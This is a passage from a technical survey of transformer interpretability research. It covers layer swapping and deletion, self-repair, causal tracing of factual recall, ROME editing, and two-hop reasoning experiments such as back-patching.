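$$\text{swap: } J_f\,g - J_g\,f \qquad\qquad \text{delete } f\text{: } -f - J_g\,f$$

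Deleting the first of two adjacent blocks removes everything it would have added to the residual stream. Swapping the two keeps both additions and changes only how the blocks respond to each other, so the order hardly matters if those responses are weak. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) gives some support for this, finding that the leading directions of adjacent blocks align hardly better than chance, although the alignment peaks at 3.8 times the baseline in the middle of a trained OLMo model.

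Middle layers that tolerate reordering don't necessarily all do the same thing. In *No Free Swap*, a preprint by an independent researcher, Garcia (2026) points out that two layers can tolerate a change of order without being able to replace each other. Garcia tests whether they can replace each other by copying one layer's weights over the other's, so that one layer runs twice and the other not at all. In GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, 98 of the 276 possible pairs passed a loose version of this test, with a divergence below 0.10. Layers 4 and 5, counting from zero, had the lowest divergence, at 0.036, while layers 0 and 1 had a divergence of 2.60. The paper contradicts itself about the last layer. It reports a divergence above 2.0 for every pair involving that layer, but also includes the last two layers among the pairs below 0.10.

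In larger models the two tests can give different results. Garcia used each to choose which layers of Qwen3-8B to remove, then measured the rise in perplexity, which increases as a model gets worse at predicting text. Removing the layers that best tolerated swapping raised perplexity several times less than removing those that best tolerated copying. In Llama-3.1-8B the two tests did equally well. A common shortcut is to remove layers whose states look alike. In Qwen3-8B, this meant removing layer 7, which raised perplexity by 9.6 percent, while the swap test led to removing layer 17, which raised it by 2.5 percent.

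### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues took the uneven damage as a sign that models work in stages. They compared it with other measurements at each depth and proposed four:

| Stage | What the layers do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine tokens into words and names | Attention goes mostly to nearby tokens; edits do the most damage |
| Feature engineering | Work out what words mean in context | Probes for meaning do best, but the logit lens shows no confident prediction |
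| Prediction ensembling | Turn those meanings into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common |
| Residual sharpening | Remove candidates and leftovers | Neurons that suppress tokens take over; MLP outputs grow |

For the second stage, they trained probes to tell whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell. The neurons that promote particular tokens appear around the midpoint and are most common at about 85 percent of the depth. For the last stage, they ran blocks of five layers twice. Repeating layers in the upper half made predictions more confident, as expected if those layers sharpen an existing distribution.

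The evidence for the second stage is weaker than for the first because it rests mainly on probes, which don't show what the model uses. Lad and colleagues say that the boundaries are approximate, that one layer may take part in several stages, and that individual tokens may not follow the average pattern. The Jacobian lens's middle band in Sonnet 4.5 overlaps the middle stages, but it comes from a different model and a different kind of measurement.

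More recently, *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) found sharp boundaries in Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model, by repeating or skipping runs of consecutive layers. Repeating or skipping a run that straddled layer 6 made accuracy collapse. Repeating layers 18 to 22 improved accuracy on a set of exam questions without retraining. Skipping a run was harmful until about layer 25 and roughly neutral after that. So a model that can lose any one middle layer may still need most of them.

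### What the upper half does for later tokens

A layer can affect the prediction at the token it is processing, and it can also write information that later tokens read. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, separated these effects in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten maths word problems. They skipped a layer and measured how much each later layer's contribution changed. In a second version, they skipped the layer only up to a certain token and measured the changes only at the tokens after it.

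Skipping a layer in the lower half changed what many later layers did. Skipping one in the upper half changed little in the layers above it, even though upper-half layers were about as important as lower ones for predicting the next token. Upper-half layers also had almost no effect on later tokens, apart from a few layers at the very top. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the upper half mostly refines the current prediction, with each layer making its own adjustment rather than producing intermediate results for other layers to build on.

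The architecture itself causes some decline, since a write near the top has few blocks left above it to carry it to later tokens. But that would produce a gradual decline, and the observed decline was abrupt. It also came at about the depth where the layers' additions shrank relative to the stream and the logit lens output began to approach the final answer. The measure takes the largest change over all tokens and prompts, so a single strongly affected token would have raised it, which makes the small values more convincing. Still, ten problems are a small sample, and they could have missed a layer that matters only for some rare kind of text.

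If models build long calculations step by step through the stack, harder problems should use higher layers. To test this, Csordás and colleagues averaged the layer numbers, weighting each layer by its effect $e_\ell$ on later tokens:

$$d = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, e_\ell}{\sum_\ell e_\ell}$$

This score did not rise with the difficulty of maths problems or with the number of facts a question combined. Each level had 20 examples, and averaging over layers could hide a small circuit that does use deeper layers for harder questions. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model reserves its upper layers for later steps of reasoning.

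Csordás and colleagues note that earlier studies of skipping and swapping layers found models robust on most tasks but not on maths. In one of these studies, removing half the layers barely changed scores on a broad multiple-choice exam but hurt maths performance. The benchmarks that Lad and colleagues used cover everyday reasoning, simple science and predicting the last word of a passage, but not maths.

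### Neighbouring layers that write against each other

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that each layer tends to undo part of what the layer just below has written. This holds in five of the seven families of open models they tested (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), but not in GPT-2 or Phi. In the five families, the cosine similarity between the contributions of neighbouring layers averages about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. If each layer only added new information, the similarity would be roughly zero or somewhat positive. The effect is strongest in the first two-thirds of the stack.

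A cosine of −0.2 is large in magnitude for vectors with 4,096 dimensions, since two random ones would almost never reach even −0.1. In OLMo 7B, the effect had not appeared after 5 percent of training but was visible after 21 percent.

To test whether the upper layer responds to the lower one, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the lower layer's contribution up and down. The larger they made it, the more strongly the upper layer opposed it. They also found signs that the opposition was selective, with some of the main directions in the lower layer's contribution almost completely reversed and others reinforced. They suggest that a layer writes several possible interpretations and the next layer, having gathered more context, removes the wrong ones. At the last token of "1,808,202", for example, a layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the first two. They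 say they did not test this idea.

Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, did test part of it, and their results count against it. They removed the previous layer's contribution $v$ from the input of the next MLP and looked at what changed. This splits what the next layer writes along $v$, measured in units of $v$'s own length, into three parts:

$$\text{total along } v = A + C - D$$

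$A$ is what attention writes along $v$, and $C$ is what the MLP writes along $v$ when $v$ is missing from its input. $D$, the damping, is how much less the MLP writes along $v$ because $v$ is in its input. The layers oppose each other when $D$ is larger than $A + C$.

Most of the damping in recent models comes from MLP gates that turn slightly negative when closed. Each neuron reads the stream along weights $u$ and multiplies the result by its gate's output $\phi(t)$, where $t$ is the gate's input. In many models $\phi$ is SiLU, $\phi(t) = t/(1+e^{-t})$. At $t=2$ the gate is open and multiplies by about 1.76. At $t=-1$ it is closed and multiplies by about −0.27 rather than 0. If the neuron writes in roughly the direction it reads, an open gate strengthens that direction and a closed gate weakens it slightly. In the gated models that Dam and Gopalakrishnan examined, 62 to 83 percent of gates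 are closed at a typical token, so the small subtractions add up.

This kind of damping doesn't single out bad proposals. In all ten gated models, the next MLP damped the previous layer's contribution less at the same token than at a different token. The pattern of reversed and reinforced directions that had suggested selectivity also appeared for contributions from other tokens. In the most direct test, Dam and Gopalakrishnan continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B while gradually removing the negative part of $\phi$. The average cosine between neighbouring layers rose from −0.184 to +0.021. With the same extra training and the usual $\phi$, it was −0.170.

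The change made the model somewhat worse at predicting text, so the negative part of $\phi$ is useful. These results are also averages, and a fifth to a third of individual directions are amplified instead of damped, so some selective correction remains possible. Gates don't fully explain why layers oppose each other, since the layers of Pythia-160m do so without gates. But a negative cosine is no longer good evidence that a model has considered and rejected an idea.

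### Self-repair

When researchers remove a component, later components often make up for part of the loss. This is called self-repair, and it makes deletion experiments hard to interpret. Suppose an attention head adds 6 points to the score of the right word, and the rest of the model adds 4. If researchers delete that head and a later head that normally adds nothing now adds 5, the score drops only from 10 to 9. Judging by the output alone, they would credit the first head with 1 point, although it supplied 6 in the normal run.

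The scaling experiment showed something like this between whole layers. When Patrawala and colleagues completely removed a layer's contribution from the next layer's input, the next layer stopped opposing it and wrote in the same direction, partly replacing what was missing. The effect was strongest in the early layers. They caution that removing a whole contribution puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that this compensation may be unrelated to the opposition seen in ordinary runs.

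The damping in Dam and Gopalakrishnan's experiment suggests an explanation for at least part of this repair. $D$ is also the amount the next MLP restores along the direction of $v$ when $v$ is removed from its input. In OLMo-1B, $D$ grew during training from almost nothing to 0.30, so the trained model replaces about 30 percent of the missing contribution within one layer. The MLP normally subtracts part of $v$, and it stops doing so when $v$ is gone. The repair therefore doesn't require the MLP to detect any damage. Some attention heads may produce repair in a similar way. They lower a word's score when earlier layers have raised it, so they lower it less when those layers no longer do.

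A deletion can also have a small effect without any repair. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved gradually between the last-token states of two unrelated prompts, taken after the first layer. The output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again, much as it did for blends of two country names in Sonnet 4.5. This happened in Qwen2 and OLMo models, with sharper jumps in larger ones. Deleting a component may therefore move the state a long way towards a point where the output jumps without reaching it, and the output wouldn't show how close the state came.

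A small effect does not show that a component did nothing, because later layers can compensate for its removal. In a further experiment, Csordás and colleagues removed a layer's contribution from the input to each later layer separately, without letting the change spread. This shows which layers respond to the contribution directly. *From Parameters to Answers* (2026) compares removing a direction once, at layer 32, with removing it at every layer from 32 to 36, in case the next layer puts it back.

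Large effects can also mislead. Lad and colleagues think of the first layer as an extension of the embedding, which puts each token into the form that the later layers work with. Without it, every later layer receives input unlike anything it was trained on, so deleting the first layer can ruin a model even if that layer holds only part of what the model knows.

### A stage or a fixed address

If swapping two middle layers barely changes a model's predictions, their exact layer numbers can't matter very much. Lad and colleagues examined what swapped layers wrote in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL. In the feature-engineering stage, the output of an MLP moved one place down was closer to the usual output of the layer it replaced than to its own. For that part of the stack, "the effect is at layer 14" is better read as "the effect is somewhat below the middle". In the next stage, MLPs wrote much the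 same thing wherever they ran, and their outputs had little in common with those of their neighbours. Which layer produces an effect therefore matters more in that stage, even if the layer's position does not.

Comparisons between models also support treating a layer's position as a stage of processing. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the states of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the 1.5B model, for every pair of layers. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, as if the larger model did similar work in smaller steps. This is a good reason to compare models by relative depth.

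This reading fails at the bottom of the stack, where moving the first layer by one place is catastrophic. It also fails at the top in some models, and at boundaries like the one at layer 6 in Qwen3-8B. Swapping neighbours moves each layer by only one place, so it doesn't show that a layer from a quarter of the way up would work three quarters of the way up.

These experiments also reveal little about any particular piece of information. Lad and colleagues averaged over a million tokens, so removing a layer that the model needs for one fact in ten thousand would hardly change the result. Even at the robust end of their range, models lost 5 percent of their original accuracy, and the average doesn't show which predictions went wrong. To find where a model holds one fact, researchers have to edit the model's internal states as it processes a prompt about that fact, as in causal tracing.

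## Where a recalled fact moves from the subject to the answer

To complete "The Space Needle is in downtown", a model has to produce "Seattle" at the last token. "Space Needle" comes earlier in the prompt, so at some layer attention must move information about the building to the last token. Above that layer, editing the residual stream at the "Space Needle" tokens should no longer change the answer.

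### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, were the first to search for this route systematically. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on each prompt:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as usual, and the researchers store every state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, so that the model usually loses the answer.
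3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back the clean state at one token and one layer, then let the model continue.

Write $P_*[o]$ for the probability of the correct word $o$ in the corrupted run. The indirect effect of a state $h_i^{\ell}$ is the probability it brings back:

$$\text{IE}(h_i^{\ell}) = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{\ell}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

Meng and colleagues averaged this over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, could complete correctly. The correct word had an average probability of 27.0 percent in the clean run and 8.5 percent in the corrupted one. Two regions of the grid stood out. One was the last token of the prompt near the top of the stack, as expected, since the prediction comes from there. The other was the last token of the subject in the middle layers, which they called the early site and which nobody had reported before.

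| What they restored | At which token | Peak layer (from 0) | Average gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state | Last of the subject | 15 | 8.7 |
| MLP outputs of ten neighbouring layers | Last of the subject | 17 | 6.6 |
| Attention outputs of ten neighbouring layers | Last of the subject | not stated | 1.6 |
| Attention outputs of ten neighbouring layers | Last of the prompt | 32 | 8.0 |

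Restoring a single state at layer 15 therefore recovers almost half of the lost probability. An appendix to the paper puts the restored probability at 15.0 percent, which would make the gain 6.5 points instead of 8.7. The best layer varies between facts, and when Meng and colleagues chose it separately for each fact, the average restored probability rose to 19.5 percent. The decisive token is not always the last one in the subject. For "Windows Media Player", the model got the manufacturer from "Windows", and for the place where Madame de Montesson died, it relied mainly on "Madame".

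Restoring a state at layer 5 can bring back the answer even if the lookup happens at layer 20, since the blocks in between work on the restored state. The peak therefore may not be the layer where the model looks up the fact. The effect is weaker in early layers partly because most names span several tokens. Restoring only the last token leaves the others noisy, and its state does not yet contain information from the rest of the name. The effect fades in late layers because information from the noisy state has already reached later tokens.

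To locate the lookup, Meng and colleagues restored a state while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restored states in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of theirs. The low-layer states therefore depend on the MLPs above them, whose contribution the higher-layer states already contain. Freezing the attention outputs instead did not produce this difference between layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject at its last token, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

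### How the noise and the window affect the result

Meng and colleagues tried several kinds of noise and found much the same pattern each time, provided the noise was strong enough to stop the model from giving the correct answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, replaced the subject with a similar one instead of adding noise, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" became "The Colosseum is in". They used 145 such pairs with GPT-2 XL and restored the MLP outputs at the last subject token, five layers at a time.

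They saw a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but it almost disappeared with replacement. Across window sizes, the highest value under noise was two to five times that under replacement. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states that never occur in normal use, which breaks some of its mechanisms. They found signs of this in another task, in which GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". An attention head in the first layer that normally detects the repeated name largely stopped doing so under noise, and by two of the three measures it even seemed to harm the answer.

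They recommend replacement, but they don't claim that the results obtained with noise are illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J replacement, rather than noise, gave the sharper peak. They also recommend measuring the difference between the scores of the two answers, here "Paris" and "Rome", rather than the probability of the right one.

The size of the restoration window also affects the result. Restoring the output of a single MLP had almost no effect in Meng and colleagues' experiments, so they restored ten at once. Their peak "at layer 17" therefore comes from restoring the MLP outputs of layers 13 to 22, a fifth of the stack. Zhang and Nanda found that restoring several layers together gives a more pronounced peak than restoring each alone and adding up the effects. When the effect is measured in probability, the softmax alone can produce this difference. Suppose the right word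 starts at 1 percent and each of five MLP outputs adds 1 to its score. Restoring one output raises the probability to 2.7 percent, and five such gains add up to about 8 points, but restoring all five together raises it by 59 points.

How much MLPs matter may also depend on the model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) finds that in models based on Qwen, early attention layers contribute more than MLPs at the last subject token. The paper argues that freezing outputs, as Meng and colleagues did, does not suppress attention enough, so it blocks each module's output instead. There were hints of this in the 2022 data, where early attention at the subject mattered more in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2.

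But attention can matter at this token without storing any facts. Early attention brings information about the rest of the name to its last token, so blocking that attention would damage recall even if the MLPs stored every fact. Meng and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the stronger early attention in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, which have fewer layers for processing the name.

### Blocking attention to date the transfer

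Causal tracing shows which states can restore the answer, but it gives only indirect evidence of when the information moves. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, measured the movement itself. In each attention head, the weight that the last token $N$ gives to an earlier token $c$ is

$$w_{N,c} = \frac{\exp(s_{N,c} + M_{N,c})}{\sum_{j \le N} \exp(s_{N,j} + M_{N,j})}$$

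where $s_{N,c}$ measures how well the query at $N$ matches the key at $c$. The mask $M$ is normally zero for earlier tokens. Setting $M_{N,c}$ to $-\infty$ makes the weight zero, so the last token can't read token $c$ in that layer. Geva and colleagues call this attention knockout. They applied it to about 1,200 facts each in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, blocking nine neighbouring layers at a time in the first model and five in the second.

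When Geva and colleagues prevented the last token from reading the subject in the middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60 percent. It fell by 35 to 45 percent when they blocked the other words, which express the relation ("is owned by", for instance), and those losses peaked at lower layers. The last token therefore seems to receive information about the relation before information about the subject. This order held whether the subject came first in the sentence or later. Almost everything the last token needed from the subject came from the subject's final token, and the prediction usually stayed the same when that was the only subject token it could read.

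Some of the 60 percent drop is unrelated to the fact, because the subject comes first in many prompts and blocking the first token hurts these models whatever the token is. One likely reason it hurts is that attention weights must add up to one. If a head gives 0.7 of its weight to the first token, 0.2 to the subject and 0.1 to everything else, blocking the first token raises the other two to 0.67 and 0.33, which changes the head's output even if the first token held nothing useful. When the researchers left the first token readable, blocking the rest of the subject caused a drop of at most 40 percent, and the peaks for the relation and the subject were still at different layers.

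A knockout also blocks only the direct path, so information can still reach the last token through a token in between or through layers outside the blocked window. Geva and colleagues chose wide windows partly for this reason. When they blocked the relation words in GPT-2 one layer at a time, the prediction hardly changed, perhaps because the model reads them over several layers.

The model may move only some of what it knows about the subject to the answer. Using the logit lens, Geva and colleagues found that the subject's state gains related words as it passes through the layers. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the state for "Iron Man" gave words including "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Cancelling ten early MLPs at the subject's token cut the share of related words by about 88 percent, while cancelling ten attention steps cut it by less than 30 percent. This supports the view that MLPs retrieve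 the facts, though it places this retrieval in lower layers than Meng and colleagues did.

They then looked at what attention added to the last token. In 68 percent of the GPT-2 prompts, the model's answer was the top word in attention's contribution at one or more layers. At those layers, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own state. So attention seems to pick out the one fact needed to answer the question, whereas Meng and colleagues had pictured it as copying. The average rank may overstate the difference, though, because the logit lens can miss content that later tokens can read.

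### The handoff in Gemma 3

Zahedi and colleagues used a simpler experiment, without noise or windows, to find where the subject's token stops affecting the answer in a more recent model, Gemma-3-4B-it. They gave the model five examples of countries and capitals, followed by "Q: Russia" and "A:". They then ran the same prompt with "Japan" in place of "Russia" and copied the state at the country token from the Japan run into the Russia run, one layer at a time. When they copied the state at any layer up to 21, the model answered "Tokyo", but from layer 22 on, it still answered "Moscow".

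They call this point the handoff. Over many pairs, copying the whole state at the best layer gave the new country's capital in 99 percent of cases. For products, it gave the new product's company in 95 percent. Edits that changed only a small part of the state also stopped working after layer 21 or 22, by which point the information had moved to the tokens after the country. At about the same depth, in a set of 20 pairs, copying the states at those later tokens began to work better than copying the country's own state.

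Zahedi and colleagues number each state by how many blocks it has passed through, so a copy at layer 21 changes what later tokens read from the country in blocks 22 to 34, while a copy at layer 22 changes what they read in blocks 23 to 34. Everything before the country is identical in the two prompts, so after a copy at layer 21 the model computes the Japan version of state 22. The two edits therefore differ only in what later tokens read in block 22, and this difference is enough to change the answer from "Moscow" to "Tokyo".

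The top answer can change at block 22 even if the fact crosses over several blocks. Suppose that blocks 20 to 23 carry 15, 30, 35 and 20 percent of the evidence about the country. If the researcher copies state 21, blocks 22 and 23 carry 55 percent of the evidence from Japan, and the top answer is "Tokyo". If the researcher copies state 22 instead, only 20 percent comes from Japan, and the top answer is "Moscow". Seeing how gradual the transfer is requires a measure that can take intermediate values, such as the difference between the two answers' scores.

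Layer 22 of 34 is about 65 percent of the way up. In GPT-2 XL, attention at the last token of the prompt had its largest effect at layer 32 of 48, or 67 percent. In a separate gradient-based analysis, Geva and colleagues found that the subject's tokens stayed relevant until about two thirds of the depth in both models they studied. The three methods have little in common, so their agreement is encouraging, but all of them used short prompts about single facts.

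### A model's own answer as the source

The same kind of measurement works when the information comes from something the model has said, and here the transfer is often gradual. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, studied how a model's answer to one yes-or-no question affects its answer to another about the same thing, such as "Is chess a sport?" followed by "Is chess mainly a hobby?". Armstrong wrote the first answer into the conversation as the model's own, once as "Yes" and once as "No". With $\ell$ for the log-odds of answering yes to the second question, the effect of the first answer is

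$$\kappa = \ell(\text{second question} \mid \text{Yes}) - \ell(\text{second question} \mid \text{No})$$

The two conversations differ only in the answer token, so any difference between the runs starts there. At a chosen layer, Armstrong subtracted the "No" state at that token from the "Yes" state and added the difference to the "No" run. Any part of $\kappa$ that this does not reproduce comes from information that later tokens had already read from the answer at lower layers. For example, if it reproduces only 40 percent of $\kappa$, the other 60 percent comes from those earlier reads.

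At the embedding, the edit reproduced the whole effect in all 22 models, as expected. In the Qwen models, the share it reproduced stayed near 100 percent until 35 to 65 percent of the depth and then fell steeply, which fits a handoff within a few layers. In the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral models, the share began to fall at 15 to 30 percent of the depth and declined slowly. In the final layers of Llama-3.1-70B, later tokens still took about 18 percent of the effect from the answer token. Those layers may be among the few near the top that still affected later tokens in Csordás and colleagues' tests.

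Because the decline is slow, an edit at a single layer can understate how much the answer token matters. For the main tests, Armstrong used the layer where the states at the answer token best predicted the size and sign of $\kappa$. Adding the difference at that layer reproduced between 13 and 87 percent of the effect in the instruction-tuned models. The 13 percent result, from Qwen3-32B, might suggest that the answer token hardly matters, but later tokens had already read most of its information by that layer. Removing one direction, shared by all the questions, at every token and throughout the layers where the share was falling left at most 17 percent of the effect in any model.

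### Whether tracing finds the layer to edit

Meng and colleagues wanted to know where facts are stored as well as how they travel, and tested their hypothesis by rewriting them. Their editing method, ROME, changes a single matrix $W$, the second of the two in one MLP. It treats $W$ as a memory that returns a value vector for each key vector. The key $k_*$ is what the MLP computes at the subject's last token. The researchers search for a value $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer, and then set

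$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$, estimated from keys in ordinary text, limits how much the edit disturbs other memories. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more probable than the old one after 100 percent of edits, to the nearest percent, and in 96 percent of rephrased prompts. Edits generalized best when made at the last subject token in the middle layers, peaking at layer 18, close to the early site. Meng and colleagues took this to confirm the trace.

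Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, objected that the match holds only on average. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each with ROME at nine different layers. If tracing locates a fact, an edit should work better at a layer with a large tracing effect for that fact. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8 percent. Editing layer 6 also changed the many facts that seemed to be stored in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

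The 94.7 percent is less striking than it looks because ROME scored above 96 percent on average at every tested layer except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to predict. The last layer differs because a change to its MLP comes too late to travel from the subject to the end of the prompt, which has nothing to do with storage. But the objection doesn't depend on this comparison alone. Hase and colleagues got the same result when they scored edits on rephrased prompts and on similar subjects. They also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across these combinations, tracing explained at most 3.2 percent more of the variance than the layer did.

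"Does Localization Inform Editing?" still credits tracing with drawing attention to the last subject token, where ROME works better than at other tokens. It argues that tracing finds where the model carries information about a fact during a run, whereas editing requires a place where changing the weights will alter the output. Tracing predicted editing success best when the editing task most resembled tracing, with noise added to the subject and the goal of restoring the correct answer. Even then, it explained only about 3 percent more of the variance in editing success than the choice of layer alone.

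Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to do so, which would let an edit at one layer override what other layers have added. They thought this would be surprising because earlier work had found that arbitrarily reordering a model's layers breaks it. Lad and colleagues' layer swaps make it less surprising, at least for neighbouring layers in the middle of the stack. Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well. If they were right, the exact layer where a fact sits should not matter for editing, and the missing correlation is stronger evidence against using tracing to choose a layer than against their account of recall.

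How ROME finds its value vector also helps explain why edits succeed so widely. The search can settle on any vector that produces the desired answer, including one much stronger than anything the model would write itself. A copied state contains only what the model would normally have there, and in Gemma such a copy had no effect from layer 22 on. ROME still worked at layer 25 of GPT-J's 28, which is probably well after the fact has moved from the subject to the answer, if GPT-J is anything like Gemma. The success of such a late edit therefore shows that the last few attention steps can still read the subject's token, but not that they normally get the fact from it.

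Armstrong's results separate editing from localization in a different way. Removing a single direction suppressed the effect of the earlier answer in all 22 models, although the attention heads that read that answer varied greatly. In the three smallest instruction-tuned models, ten heads accounted for the whole effect, but in the models with 70 billion parameters or more, the top ten carried only 28 to 40 percent. In one 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, changing the system prompt reversed the sign of the same ten heads' contribution. An experimenter could remove the effect without knowing which heads contributed or how much, but the range of layers to edit came from measuring where later tokens read the answer.

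## Two-hop questions and facts that arrive too late

A two-hop question asks for a fact about something it doesn't name. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model has to find that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Researchers call Texas, the unnamed middle item, the bridge entity. Unless the model writes "Texas" out first, it has to find both facts in a single forward pass. Each block can use only what lower blocks have produced, so the model has to identify Texas at a lower layer than the one where it looks up the capital.

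This causes trouble if the layers that can look up the capital come too early. Suppose the MLPs in layers 5 to 18 can look it up. If the prompt contains the word "Texas", all 14 can use it. If the model first has to work out Texas from Dallas and finishes at layer 10, only the last eight can. If it finishes at layer 20, none can, and the model fails even though it can answer each half of the question separately.

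### Back-patching

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, tested this idea on questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They built 82,020 questions from Wikidata and used six Llama and Pythia models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. A model can sometimes skip the bridge entity, for instance by associating "Imagine" directly with Yoko Ono, so for each model they dropped any question it still answered correctly without the song's title or without the word "performer". They then compared questions the model got right with questions it got wrong despite answering both halves correctly.

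To find the bridge entity, they inserted the model's states into a second prompt that leads the model to describe what each state encodes. They found the bridge entity this way at the last token of "Imagine" in 41 to 78 percent of cases. In the five smaller models, which have 32 to 40 layers, it first appeared at layer 5 to 12 on average. When these models answered correctly, the answer first appeared at the last token of the original prompt at layer 13 to 17 on average, after the bridge entity, as expected.

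If the second lookup fails because the upper layers lack the necessary facts, it should help to send an upper state through the lower layers again. Biran and colleagues ran the prompt once, saved the state of one token at a source layer, and put it back at the same token at a lower target layer in a second run:

$$h_i^{\ell_{\text{target}}} \leftarrow h_i^{\ell_{\text{source}}}, \qquad \ell_{\text{target}} < \ell_{\text{source}}$$

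This method is called back-patching. It adds no outside information, because the state comes from the same model and the same prompt. The blocks between the two layers process the state twice. The table gives the share of failed questions for which back-patching produced the right answer.

| Model | Layers | Failed questions | Repaired at the end of the first hop ("Imagine") | Repaired at the last token ("is") |
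|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 351 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 413 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 371 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 595 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 202 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 372 | 63% | 62% |

These rates are generous, because a question counted as repaired if any combination of source and target layer worked. A model with 32 layers has 496 combinations. If each one independently had a 0.1 percent chance of producing the right name, 39 percent of questions would count as repaired by luck. Real combinations are far from independent, so the share repaired by luck would be lower, but counting how often back-patching produces a particular wrong name of the same kind would be a good control. Biran and colleagues don't present the method as a practical way to answer questions, since nobody knows in advance which layers to use, and they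 expect writing out the steps to work much better.

Where back-patching worked is better evidence than how often it worked. At the last token, it worked mostly from upper layers to lower ones, as expected if the lower layers have facts that the upper ones lack. At the end of the first hop, it worked mostly when the source was a low layer. There it seems to have fixed a different problem, by giving the model a second try at finding John Lennon.

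The evidence on timing is mixed. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and at 11.9 when it failed. It also appeared later in failed cases in three other models, but slightly earlier in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B. Biran and colleagues also report that information tends to leave the first hop earlier in failed cases, at layer 7.5 instead of 10.2 in Llama 3 8B. However, they used a looser test for failed cases, which could by itself produce an earlier layer. They measured the layer partly by blocking attention from the last token to the first hop. For correct answers, the block had to make the answer wrong, whereas for failures any change in the text was enough.

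### Letting lower layers read higher ones

Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, only partly agree that the second hop comes too late. For 568 questions such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", they compared how Llama 2 7B ranked the right answer (Leopold) and two wrong ones. The model ranked the right answer highest of the three in 52 percent of cases, the bridge entity (Mozart's mother, Maria) in 42 percent, and the result of skipping a step (Mozart's own wife, Constanze) in 5 percent.

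They explain the frequent "Maria" by word order. The state at "mother" can't depend on "spouse", which comes later, so it is the same as in the simpler prompt "Mozart's mother is". Its upper layers therefore already favour "Maria" as the next word. When the last token reads this state around layer 28, it receives information that strongly favours "Maria", along with information from which the remaining layers could derive "Leopold". Those layers do raise the score of "Leopold", so the fact isn't entirely missing from them, but they raise the score of "Maria" more.

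Yu and colleagues then built a trained counterpart to back-patching. After an ordinary run, a low layer computes queries from its own states and attends to the states of higher layers:

$$B = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(h_{\text{low}}W^q)(h_{\text{high}}W^k)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) h_{\text{high}}W^v W^o$$

The software adds $B$ to the low layer's input and runs the model again. Training adjusts only the four new matrices, which determine what information to bring down and from which token, so nobody has to guess a pair of layers. With the new attention at layer 6, accuracy on questions like those of Biran and colleagues rose from 11.5 to 47.8 percent in Llama 3 8B, and by similar amounts in three other models. In the Mozart example, the last token at layer 6 drew mainly on the states at "mother" from layers 27 to 30.

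The baseline is the original model, which was not trained on these questions, so some of the gain may come from training on them. A smaller experiment, with models trained from scratch on sums of two and three numbers, controls for this better. A one-layer transformer got 83.8 percent right, a two-layer transformer 92.5 percent, and a one-layer transformer with back attention 93.8 percent.

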